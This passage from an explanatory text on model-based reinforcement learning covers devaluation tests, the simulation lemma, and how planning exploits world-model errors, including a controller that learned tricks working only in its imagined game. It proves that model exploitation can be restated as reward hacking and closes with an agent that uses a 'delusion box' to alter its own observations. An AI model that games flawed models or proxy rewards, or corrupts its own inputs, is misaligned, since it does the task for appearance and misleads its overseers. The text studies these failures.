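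A further objection is that model-based learning is a matter of degree. Many methods, including MuZero and Dyna, combine a model with stored values. A predictive representation stores which states tend to follow each state, so an agent can estimate values without planning. Miller and colleagues suggest that model-free and model-based learning both contribute to a single goal-directed system, and that habits are a separate mechanism.

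Their objections are mainly about animals and people. A Q-learning robot would still fail the devaluation test, since it would need new experience to lower its estimates. But if methods can mix stored values with prediction, knowing that an agent has a model isn't enough to tell whether it will pass.

### The robot when the long way stops paying

Nobody seems to have published a devaluation test of Dreamer or MuZero, so the following analysis applies the test to the robot at the fork as a thought experiment, based on how the different agents work.

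Each robot has learned to take the long way, which is worth 4.5, compared with 1 for the short way. The payoff at the end of the corridor then falls from 5 to 0, so the short way becomes the better choice.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish between setting a reward to zero silently and telling the agent about the change. After a silent change, even a perfect planner would take the long way once more, because it couldn't know that the reward had changed. For a fair test, the engineers therefore enter the new reward wherever the robot's design allows, without letting the robot drive down the corridor.

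| Type of robot | What must happen before it takes the short way |
|---|---|
| Planner with a separate reward function | Nothing beyond its usual planning |
| Predictive representation with separate rewards | Nothing beyond recalculating the values |
| Dyna-Q | Two practice steps in its corrected model |
| Dreamer | New training of the policy on imagined rollouts |
| MuZero | New training of its reward and value predictions |
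| Q-learning | Two more real trips down the long way |

The planner's world model still correctly predicts that the long way leads to the corridor. With the new reward, the rollout returns 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the robot immediately takes the short way.

Dyna-Q first has to simulate going on from the corridor, which lowers its estimate for that action from 5 to 0. It then has to simulate taking the long way at the fork, which lowers its estimate for that action from 4.5 to 0. It passes the test if it has time for both steps first and fails if it has to choose immediately, so an observer who gave it a short break might mistake it for a planner.

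Suppose the engineers correct Dreamer's reward predictor so that it gives 0 at the end of the corridor. The robot still takes the long way, because its policy doesn't use the reward predictor when it acts. More practice on imagined rollouts would change the policy without any real trips, and a Dreamer 3 agent that was still training would get this practice automatically. Until then, the robot keeps heading for a place where the model predicts no reward. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent. In Dreamer, the only such mechanism is training, which doesn't operate at the moment the robot chooses an action.

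MuZero searches forward whenever it acts, so it seems to be the kind of system Butlin has in mind. But its rewards and values are learned predictions, and it has no separate reward function to edit. The search still finds a reward of 5 at the end of the corridor and returns 4.5 for the long way. To change this, MuZero has to train on episodes in which going on from the corridor yields no reward, which the engineers could produce by altering the rewards in stored episodes.

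Overriding the predicted reward during the search would only partly help, because the value network would still give the corridor a value of 5. The first simulated path down the long way would return 4.5, and later ones would return 0. The long way's average return would not drop below the short way's 1 until the fifth visit, so a short search could still choose the long way.

Dreamer and MuZero both have a world model but lack the flexibility that makes it plausible to say an agent acts for reasons, so a world model alone isn't enough. The agent also needs a representation of each outcome's current value that it can update separately and that affects its next choice. Butlin's requirement of forward search excludes a trained Dreamer but not MuZero.

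Butlin could reply that MuZero acts for a reason that is out of date. A person who walks to a shop without knowing that it has closed still has a reason for going. But if someone tells her, she can use this information immediately, whereas MuZero can't use such information immediately. The account of belief that Dung adopts requires information to be separate enough from motivation for a system to combine the same information with different wants. MuZero's value for the corridor merges what lies ahead with how much it is worth, so it is a poor candidate for a belief in this sense.

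Passing the test doesn't prove planning either. If a sign at the fork shows the current payoff, a model-free robot trained with signs showing both 5 and 0 would switch as soon as the sign changed, without predicting anything. The robot with a predictive representation also switches at once, because it multiplies the new reward of 0 by a stored 0.9. But if a closed door made the long way lead to another room, that robot's stored expectations would be wrong until it relearned them, whereas a planner could use the new route as soon as its model included the door.

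If a language agent turned back when told in words that the reward was gone, that would be weak evidence, because its training text contains many descriptions of people giving up on things that have lost their value. Schulz and Scheuber raise this problem for psychiatric experiments on language models. They argue that a result is no help in choosing between two explanations that both predict it, and they recommend interventions for which the explanations predict different results. For the robot, engineers could disable the rollouts and see whether it still switched.

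In the closest reported experiment, by the Obelisk Team, the agent usually changed its choice when an outcome lost its value. Its simulated trials included the new reward, so it could have learned about the change before choosing.

### Whether anything matters to the robot

Even the planner that passes the test may seem to have no reasons, because nothing matters to it. The 5 at the end of the corridor is only a number in its calculations. If the engineers changed it to −5, the robot would avoid the corridor, but it is hard to see how the change would leave the robot better or worse off.

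One reply is that acting for a reason doesn't require feeling. A person can file a tax return because the deadline is on Friday and feel nothing about it. This example shows that someone can act for a reason without feeling anything at the time. But she can still feel things, and may care about avoiding a fine, so it doesn't show that something that never feels anything could have reasons.

The debate about moral agency contains a similar distinction. Semler (2025) describes a view on which agents must be aware of their deliberation and consciously control their actions. The philosopher Maureen Sie rejects this requirement for individual moral actions but still holds that a moral agent must be conscious. Someone could likewise hold that only a conscious agent can act for reasons, even if it doesn't consciously deliberate about or control each action. Dung assumes that acting for reasons doesn't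 require consciousness, but he calls the assumption controversial and the question open.

The objection can also be made without mentioning feeling. In a 1993 example by Warren Quinn, a man has a mental state that makes him turn on any radio he finds, although he sees nothing good in doing so. He seems to have no reason to turn on radios. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, Butlin used this example in 2024 to argue that representing a goal isn't enough for having a desire. He thought that desires must also play a role in practical reasoning and develop through processes that make them fit together, as when frustration leads someone to give up one of two conflicting aims.

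This is a problem for Butlin's fourth step if "counts in favour" means that the action is really worth doing. The step is easier to defend if the phrase means only that the action serves a goal the system already has. Quinn's man has no reason to want radios on, but he does turn a particular knob for a reason, because it switches on the radio. The planner likewise has a reason to take the long way while it pays 5, and loses that reason when the payoff falls to 0. It can have this kind of reason without feeling anything or having any reason to want the reward.

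## How planning finds and uses a model's errors

Suppose a planning robot takes the longer path at a fork because its model predicts a reward of 5 there. It would do the same if the prediction were wrong. Every learned model contains errors, and planning can make them more harmful. Rollouts feed wrong predictions back into the model, which can compound the errors, and a planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted return tends to pick one whose return the model overestimates.

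### Wrong predictions and wrong rankings

A prediction error is a difference between what the model predicts for one step and what actually happens. Errors compound when a rollout builds later predictions on earlier wrong ones. Model exploitation occurs when one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real world.

Suppose the fork has a third exit, a staircase the robot has never tried. The stairs lead to a dead end with no reward, but the model predicts that they lead to a storeroom with a reward of 6. The predicted return for the stairs is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, compared with 4.5 for the long way, so the robot takes the stairs and receives no reward. Planning can therefore exploit a single prediction error, even when errors don't compound.

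Large errors can also be harmless. If a model doubles every reward, the short way scores 2 and the long way scores 9, and the robot still makes the right choice.

An agent can exploit flaws in its model, as the term is defined, without looking for them. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives examples ranging from agents that pass through walls in a simulated maze to a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving.

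### How errors compound

Suppose a model is right 99% of the time at each step, independently of what happened before. The chance that a whole rollout is right then falls with its length:

- 15 steps, the rollout length in Dreamer 3's table of settings: 0.86
- 40 steps, the limit in *World-Gymnast*: 0.67
- 100 steps: 0.37
- 2,100 steps, the longest possible run in Ha and Schmidhuber's shooting game: less than one in a billion

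Agents have nevertheless learned to play well in models like these, because a rollout doesn't have to be right throughout to be useful.

Real errors aren't independent either. A wrong prediction can put the model in a state unlike anything in its training data, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. An error can also disappear. If two corridors end at the same door, a rollout that put the robot in the wrong corridor is right again once the robot reaches the door.

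### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's value using the model's errors at single steps. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved it for an agent that explores an unknown environment and needs to know when it has visited a state often enough to rely on its model there. They showed that if all the model's transition probabilities and rewards are accurate enough, every policy has nearly the same return in the model as in the environment. Doubling the horizon multiplies the number of visits their proof requires by at least 16.

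Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form that is now usual. It has three conventions:

- Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). This number is also called the effective horizon.
- For every policy, the model's expected reward in each state is within ε_R of the real one.
- For every policy and state, the predicted and real probabilities of the next states differ by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Half of this sum is the share of probability the model puts in the wrong place, so a model that misplaces 1% has an ε_T of 0.02.

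Then, for every policy and every starting state,

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

where V is the policy's real value and V̂ its value in the model. In words, the lemma limits how badly the model can misjudge the value of any one policy, given the largest error the model makes at any single step. The effective horizon is squared in the second term because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to misplace the agent and also makes each such mistake cost more.

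Lobel and Parr found that this limit is much higher than it needs to be. It adds the full ε_T at every step, as if probability that had already gone to the wrong state could go wrong again, and over a long horizon the total exceeds 100%. They instead tracked how much the real and predicted distributions over states overlap. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. For a model that misplaces 1% at each step, this gives the same 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.37 after 100 as before. Their new limit is the lowest possible:

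|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The following table applies both limits to a model that predicts rewards perfectly and misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

| Discount | Highest possible value | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

The last row uses Dreamer 3's discount. At that discount, the original limit is more than three times the highest possible value, so it rules nothing out. Even under the new limit, the model's estimate of a policy's value could be off by about three quarters of the highest possible value.

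An example adapted from Lobel and Parr shows how a small error in a model can cause a large error in value. A robot earns a reward of 1 at every step while it stays on a ledge, but at each step it has a 1% chance of falling off for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, the real value of staying on the ledge is about 50. If the model leaves out the risk of falling, the estimated value is 100.

If a model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most some limit, an agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate can lose up to twice that limit compared with the best policy. The loss is largest when the estimate is too low by the full limit for the best policy and too high by the same amount for the chosen one.

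In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson gives the lemma as an exact equation for a model with correct rewards:

Q − Q̂ = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V

Q and Q̂ are the real and predicted returns for taking each action and then following a given policy. The factor (P − P̂)V is the error in the expected value of the next state. The factor before it adds up these errors over all the states and actions the policy reaches in the model, discounting later ones. For the robot, taking the stairs has an error of 0.9 × (0 − 6) = −5.4. A policy that never takes the stairs has no error from them, however wrong the model is about where they lead, so the agent's choice of policy also determines which of the model's errors affect its predicted return.

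### Why choosing makes errors worse

Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all worth 0. The model's estimate of each plan is off by a random amount drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The model is unbiased, because its estimate of any given plan is as likely to be too low as too high. But the agent picks the plan with the highest of the 100 estimates, which is about 2.5 on average, even though that plan is also worth 0.

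The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans. It is about 3.9 for 10,000 plans and 4.9 for a million, roughly the number of ten-step sequences available to an agent with four actions. A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

When all the plans are worth the same, the agent loses nothing whichever one it picks. But if one of the 100 plans is really worth 1, the agent picks it only about 8% of the time, because with 99 other plans, the model usually overestimates at least one by enough to make it look better.

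The effect is stronger when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose all 100 plans are again worth 0, but the agent knows 90 of them well and the other ten are unfamiliar. Its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar plans and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. The agent now picks an unfamiliar plan more than 99% of the time. Because the estimates for unfamiliar plans vary more, one of them is almost always the highest, even though nothing in the agent's design favours those plans.

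Jinke He and colleagues found conditions in MuZero that allow planning to exploit a model's errors. MuZero's model made larger errors for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose, and its search performed badly when nothing steered it towards familiar actions.

These calculations assume that each plan's error is independent. In practice, plans that begin with the same steps share the errors in those steps, so a million overlapping plans contain far fewer than a million independent errors. Learning in imagination, however, changes the policy thousands of times, each time towards a higher predicted return, so it can gradually reach an error that a random sample of plans would almost never include.

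### The monsters that stopped firing

Ha and Schmidhuber saw this happen in their shooting game. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

As in the car-racing experiment, the researchers trained the encoder and the recurrent network on 10,000 recorded games of random play. They then evolved a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the resulting model.

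The model had learned much of how the game works. It moved the player in the right direction, stopped the player at the walls, and could keep several fireballs moving along their paths. But it didn't reproduce the number of monsters correctly. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters from firing any fireballs. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way.

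Neither trick works in the real game, so *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as exploiting a flaw in the world model. A player who uses a programming error in a real game wins that game, but this controller could win only the imagined version.

Ha and Schmidhuber suggest two reasons why the controller could exploit the model's errors. First, it could reach situations far from those in the recordings, where the model was likely to be wrong. Second, it received the recurrent network's hidden state as input. Inside the model, this is like reading the game engine's memory, when an ordinary player sees only the screen. The controller could therefore learn movements that changed the hidden state in its favour.

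To make such tricks harder to find, the researchers made the model more random. The network predicts a distribution over possible next states, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from it. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
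| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scored 210 ± 108 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820 ± 58.

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the end in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber say that a policy trained at 0.10 does even worse than random play, but the scores vary too much to be sure, since the policy scored 193 and random play scored 210.

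The failure at a temperature of 0.10 also differs from the trick in the early experiments. The simulated monsters never shot, no matter what the player did, because the model never switched to the less common outcome in which a fireball forms. Almost any policy would have survived without a trick, so training couldn't separate good policies from bad ones.

At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game. Fireballs moved less predictably, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, explains that an agent able to survive in this noisier environment can do well in the original. At 1.30, the model was too difficult, and the controller learned a safer but less successful strategy.

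Anyone choosing a temperature from the simulated scores alone would have picked 0.10, the worst of the five. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best setting because they tested every controller in the real game.

The simulated scores were too high at the three lower temperatures and too low at the two higher ones. This doesn't show that any one model ranked policies wrongly, because each controller played in a model with a different temperature. The early experiments are better evidence of model exploitation, because evolution selected the trick over other ways of moving within the same model.

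### A definition and an impossibility result

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from May, gives model exploitation a formal definition. It keeps the reward, the discount and the starting states fixed and compares two transition models, which give the probabilities of the next state after each action. One can be the real environment, T, and the other the agent's model, T′. J_T(π) is the expected return of policy π under T. The two are exploitable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

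J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

For the robot with the storeroom error, π could be taking the long way and π′ taking the stairs. The definition doesn't account for the size of the difference, so an inversion that reduces the agent's return by a thousandth of a point counts as much as one that eliminates all of it.

Two kinds of model can't be exploited. A trivial model gives every policy the same value, so it doesn't rank them. The shooting-game model was close to this at a temperature of 0.10. An equivalent model ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, including ties. In principle, a useful model could also fall between these extremes, treating some unequal policies as tied but never reversing a ranking.

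The paper's main theorem rules this out for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all the policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, if neither the environment nor the model is trivial, the model either ranks all policies exactly as the environment does or reverses the order of at least one pair.

A much smaller error at the fork shows how easily this happens. Suppose the robot's model gives the stairs one chance in nine of leading to the corridor. It then values them at 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5 instead of 0. The model still ranks the three exits correctly, and a robot that picks the best one takes the long way. But the set of all policies also includes those that choose at random:

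| Policy at the fork | Real value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always the short way | 1 | 1 |
| Long way 20% of the time, stairs 80% | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The first policy is really better, but the model ranks the second higher.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value changes smoothly with its action probabilities. At each policy, one direction of change raises the real value fastest, and one raises the value in the model fastest. If these directions differ, a small change to the policy can raise one value while lowering the other, so the policies before and after the change form an inverted pair. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the mathematical form of the values implies that they agree everywhere, and the model is equivalent to the environment.

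The problem remains even if the robot is restricted to good policies, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, however small. In the same example, taking the long way 90% of the time and the short way otherwise has a value of 4.15 in both the building and the model. Taking the long way 92% of the time and the stairs otherwise is worse in the building, at 4.14, but better in the model, at 4.18. The theorem also covers almost deterministic policies, which give one action in each state a probability above some threshold below 1.

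### Why a small set of policies gives no guarantee

Considering only a few policies may not prevent exploitation, although it can prevent reward hacking, the corresponding problem with a stand-in reward. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that for a finite set of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, there is always a stand-in reward that ranks the policies differently from the intended reward without reversing the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions don't guarantee a world model with this property.

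The counterexample has two rooms with two buttons each, and the robot is equally likely to start in either room. The left button pays 1 in the first room and the right button pays 1 in the second, while the other buttons pay nothing. The set contains three policies, which at a discount of 0.9 have these values:

- always pressing the button that pays: 10
- always pressing the left button: between 0.5 and 9.5, depending on where the buttons send the robot
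- always pressing the button that doesn't pay: 0

Every possible model ranks these policies in the same order, so all the models are equivalent. No model therefore ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair.

The counterexample disproves a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that small sets lead to exploitation. In it, a robot could use any model to choose between the three policies and never get their order wrong. The paper doesn't determine which conditions would provide a guarantee.

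When an agent has only a few policies to choose from, whether its model is safe depends on which errors the model has. If the robot considers only the three exits, and not random choices among them, the model that values the stairs at 0.5 is safe and the one that values them at 5.4 is not.

### A safe horizon for small inversions

Since small inversions are nearly unavoidable, the paper also defines a weaker condition. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than ε in the environment and the other is better by more than ε in the model. The designer chooses the tolerance ε, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes for any state and action.

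For rewards between 0 and 1, the model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If an inversion has both differences above ε, the model's errors about the two policies add up to more than 2ε. Lobel and Parr's limit applies to the error for each policy, so such an inversion can't happen if that limit is at most ε.

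With a tolerance of 1, a model that misplaces at most 1% has a safe horizon of 11 steps. For a horizon of 101 steps, about nine times as long, the model can misplace at most 0.01%, a hundredth as much. At Dreamer 3's effective horizon of 333 steps, it could misplace no more than about one part in 110,000. Even if the designer tolerated inversions of a tenth of the highest possible value, it could misplace only about one part in 3,000.

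The formula is tight, so for every tolerance and error, some pair of models becomes exploitable as soon as the horizon exceeds H. Most pairs are much safer. The paper compares four pairs of models in a three-state environment with a discount of 0.9, which makes the highest possible value 10. The comparison covers policies that differ only in how often they choose one of two actions.

| Second model in the pair | Largest misplaced share (δ) | Largest actual inversion | Limit from the theorem |
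|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions have the same effects | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| First model blended with a uniform guess | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Found by random search | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Found by random search | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The last two rows show that the size of the prediction error is a poor guide to the damage it causes. The third model misplaced more probability than the fourth, but its largest inversion was less than a sixth the size of the fourth's.

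A safe horizon is hard to calculate for a real agent because δ is the largest error in any state, including states the agent has never visited. In the storeroom example, the robot's model is completely wrong about the stairs, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. An engineer who doesn't know about the dead end cannot find this out from the model.

### Average error and worst-case error

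Engineers usually test a model by its average error on recorded experience, which is much easier to measure than δ. Suppose the robot's recordings contain 10,000 steps, ten of them on the stairs. A model that is always wrong about the stairs and always right elsewhere has an average error of 0.1%, but a policy that takes the stairs on every trip runs into the error every time.

A limit on average error therefore tells us little about the new policies that planning is meant to find, though it is useful for policies that behave much like those in the recordings. The simulation lemma avoids this weakness by assuming a limit on the error in every state. But it still limits only how large the error in a value can be, while the 2026 definition depends on whether the values are in the right order.

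The lemma can sometimes also show which of two policies is better. If the model predicts a higher value for one policy, and the difference is more than twice the limit on the model's error, that policy must be better. At a discount of 0.9 and with 1% of the probability misplaced, a difference of more than 1.65 is enough. Policies with nearly equal predicted values can still be ranked in the wrong order, but if the limit is small, the worse policy's true value is only slightly lower.

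### What the theorem means for trained agents

The theorem proves that an inverted pair of policies exists. It doesn't show that training will lead the agent to the worse policy in the pair, or that the difference will matter. In the example with near-optimal policies, the robot loses 0.01 by making the wrong choice.

Dreamer 4's model surely doesn't rank every policy correctly, as the strict definition requires, since it sometimes blurs inventory items and doesn't retain what has been out of view for too long. Practice inside it still made the agent much more successful at getting an iron pickaxe in the real game. The shooting-game model at a temperature of 0.50 was also imperfect, and practice in it was useless. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

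It also assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't formally cover Dreamer's continuous latent states or agents that see only part of their environment. A set of policies contains an open set, as the theorem requires, only if it allows small changes to the action probabilities in each state independently of the others. A network with fewer parameters than the environment has states can't make all those changes. The theorem therefore almost certainly doesn't apply to the 1,088-parameter controller in the shooting game, even though that controller did exploit its model. A planner that compares a fixed list of action sequences has a finite set of options, for which there is no general result either way.

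Training and planning search for high predicted returns, and the calculation with 100 plans shows how such a search favours overestimates. The worst-case result therefore matters more than it would if agents chose policies at random, because they would then rarely pick one whose return the model badly overestimates. This makes exploitation a realistic danger for a particular agent, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens and how much it lowers the agent's real return.

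Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe exploitation of a model's errors as essentially unavoidable when the model is imperfect, but concentrated in practice where it has too little training data. In one of their experiments, models trained on 500 steps in 10-by-10 mazes predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. In the maze they show in detail, the errors were mostly where several models trained for that maze disagreed. The experiment measured prediction errors and disagreement, but not how often a planner would exploit those errors.

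An error in the model can escape notice even when a person compares the imagined routes. For example, two routes may lead from the same start to the same goal, one in seven steps around a wall and the other in three steps through it. Someone asked which route does the task better may choose the one through the wall because it reaches the goal sooner.

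## False belief or different goal: what an agent with a faulty model pursues

When a faulty model leads an agent to the wrong place, we can describe the agent as having pursued the right goal with a false belief about how to reach it, or as having pursued a different goal.

Suppose the robot's model predicts that the second step of the short way pays 10, when it really pays nothing. The predicted returns are:

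- short way: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10
- long way: 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

The robot takes the short way and gets a reward of 1. A second robot has a correct model of the building, but its reward function assigns 10 to the place at the end of the short way. It also compares 10 with 4.5 and takes the short way. Someone watching the fork sees both robots make the same turn, although the first needs a better model and the second needs a different reward function.

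### Three places for the error

The first robot's prediction of 10 could come from three different errors:

- **Dynamics.** The model predicts that the short way leads to a vault, which really does pay 10. In fact it leads to an empty room.
- **Reward.** The model correctly predicts that the robot will reach the empty room, but predicts a reward of 10 there.
- **Value.** The robot looks only one step ahead. It correctly predicts a reward of 1 and the empty room, but its value estimate for that room is 10 instead of 0.

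Changing the task can distinguish some of these errors. Suppose the engineers now want the robot to fetch a box from the vault. The robot with the dynamics error takes the short way again, because it still predicts that the vault is there. The robot with the reward error has no reason to, because its error concerned only the old reward. An error in dynamics works like a false belief about the building and can mislead the robot on any task. A value estimate combines what will happen with how much reward it will bring, so the estimate of 10 doesn't show which is wrong.

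An agent that learns in imagination, such as Dreamer, trains its policy towards a high predicted return, which in general equals the real return only where the predictions are right. Real rewards affect the policy only indirectly, as training data for the model and the critic. We can describe Dreamer as pursuing real reward but sometimes predicting it badly, or as pursuing predicted reward and often getting real reward as a result, and both descriptions fit the algorithm.

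### Rebuilding a false model as a wrong reward

*Model exploitation* occurs when a model with wrong dynamics reverses the real order of two policies. This seems to be a problem of false belief, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every such case can also be expressed as reward hacking, because some proxy reward reverses the order of the same two policies in an environment with the correct dynamics.

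The proof uses visit counts. F_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of a policy is the sum of R(s, a) × F_π(s, a) over all states and actions. Let π be the policy that is really better and π′ the one the model prefers. The stand-in reward is the difference between their visit counts in the real environment:

R′ = F_π′ − F_π

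The reward function R′ gives each state and action the reward F_π′ − F_π, where F is a policy's visit count. This reward is positive for whatever π′ does more often than π, and negative for whatever π′ does less often. Under R′, the value of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of (F_π′ − F_π)² over all states and actions. This sum is positive because two policies with different real values can't have the same visit counts.

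For the robot whose model places the vault at the end of the short way, the numbers are:

| State and action | Visits, long way | Visits, short way | Stand-in reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, short way | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty room, go on | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fork, long way | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Corridor, go on | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

Under R′, the short way is worth 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 and the long way −1.81. A robot with a perfect model and this reward would take the short way.

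The construction guarantees agreement only about those two policies, so the two explanations of the robot's first choice can still predict different choices when it has another option. Suppose the fork also has a staircase to a dead end, which the robot's model predicts correctly. The stairs are worth 0 both under R′ and in the faulty model, but the long way is worth less than 0 under R′ and 4.5 in the faulty model. If someone blocked the short way, a robot pursuing R′ would take the stairs, and the robot with the faulty model would take the long way.

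An error in predicted reward needs no such construction, because the learned predictor is already a proxy for the intended reward. If the predictor ranks two policies in the opposite order from the intended reward, that is reward hacking by definition.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose a robot has two buttons, and the intended reward gives 1 for each press of the left button, while a stand-in reward gives 1 for each press of the right. At a discount of 0.9, always pressing left has a value of 10 under the intended reward and 0 under the stand-in, and these values are swapped for always pressing right. This is reward hacking, but no error about where the buttons lead could reproduce it. The intended reward depends only on which button the robot presses, so under every possible dynamics model it still gives always pressing left a value of 10 and always pressing right a value of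 0.

Rewards and dynamics differ in this way partly because a reward function can take any values, so changing the sign of every reward reverses all of the agent's preferences. Transition probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, so changing them provides no similarly general way to reverse those preferences.

### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal the goal

Watching a person in many situations isn't enough to identify her goal, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy, p(R). The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, and false beliefs are among the limitations that make her behaviour less than rational. They assume that the observer already knows her whole policy and her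 environment, so watching her for longer wouldn't help.

Even then, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could be a rule that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Applied to a robot that takes the short way, their method gives these explanations, among others:

- All actions have a reward of 0, and the planner produces the short way regardless.
- The robot gets 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, and it always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
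- The robot gets −1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, and it always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out these three, absurd as they sound. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three, while a sensible explanation of a person has to add a great deal, such as how strongly each bias affects each decision. Reversing the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation, and having the planner look for the worst outcome, gives another explanation of about the same length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from what she wants to avoid.

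The argument has two weaknesses. It depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since a language designed for the purpose could make any explanation short. It also relies on the conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge one another, so they must share some such assumptions.

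A robot's behavior is easier to explain than a person's because its engineers can read its code. If they know that the planner picks the action with the highest predicted return, they can rule out that it is seeking the worst outcome. The remaining possible causes are the model and the reward function, which they may be able to change one at a time.

### Correcting the model

To tell a false belief from a different goal, the engineers can correct the model's predictions without changing the reward function and see whether the behaviour stops. Once the first robot's model predicts the empty room, the short way is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and a robot that plans at the fork takes the long way next time. The second robot's model was already right, so its engineers have nothing to correct and it keeps taking the short way.

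This reverses the devaluation test, which changes the value of an outcome but not the predictions about how to reach it. Editing the model directly also gives a clearer result than sending the robot to look, because a real trip could retrain the robot's policy and values as well as its model.

The result is harder to interpret when the error is in the predicted reward. If the engineers change the first robot's predicted reward for the empty room from 10 to 0, it takes the long way. The second robot would do the same if they made that change to its reward function. The two numbers have the same effect when the robots are choosing a route, so the engineers can't tell from this test that one is a belief and the other a goal.

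The two numbers have different origins, which is a reason to distinguish them. Dreamer 3's training reduces the difference between predicted rewards and the rewards the environment returns. A prediction of 10 for an empty room is wrong by that standard, and more experience of the room should correct it. The second robot doesn't compare its reward function with anything. It is therefore reasonable to call the first number a false prediction, but only because of how the first robot learns, not how it chooses.

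### When the error has moved into the policy

Correcting the model may also leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. If the robot's policy learned to take the short way in the faulty model, and the robot now acts on that policy alone, it will keep taking the short way. By the test, the robot seems to have a different goal, even though its behaviour began with a wrong prediction. A Dreamer robot would likewise keep heading for a reward its model no longer predicts, and repairing the shooting-game model after training wouldn't stop the controller from making the movements that had kept simulated monsters from firing.

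The engineers can extend the test by training the policy further in the corrected model, with the reward function unchanged. If the robot then learns to take the long way, its old behaviour depended on the model's error. A robot whose reward function assigns 10 to the empty room would still take the short way after the same training. This tests the policy together with the model, the reward function and the learning method.

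If only the policy remains, it is no longer possible to tell a false belief from a different goal. Engineers could train one policy in the faulty model with the intended reward, and another in a correct model with a reward of 10 for the empty room. In a problem this small, the two networks could be identical. If the engineers then copied them into new robots and deleted everything else, no experiment on the copies could show which had come from a false prediction. Butlin's account of agency depends partly on a system's history, so on that account the copies might still differ. But since they would behave identically in every situation, it seems better to say that each has a habit that either a false belief or a different goal could have produced. The history would still matter to the engineers, who need to know what to fix before they train the next robot.

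### Agents that deceive their own sensors

The robot's model is wrong by accident, but a capable agent might also be able to make its own observations misleading. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an agent with access to a *delusion box*, a program that can change any observation before it reaches the agent. The agent writes this program as part of its action.

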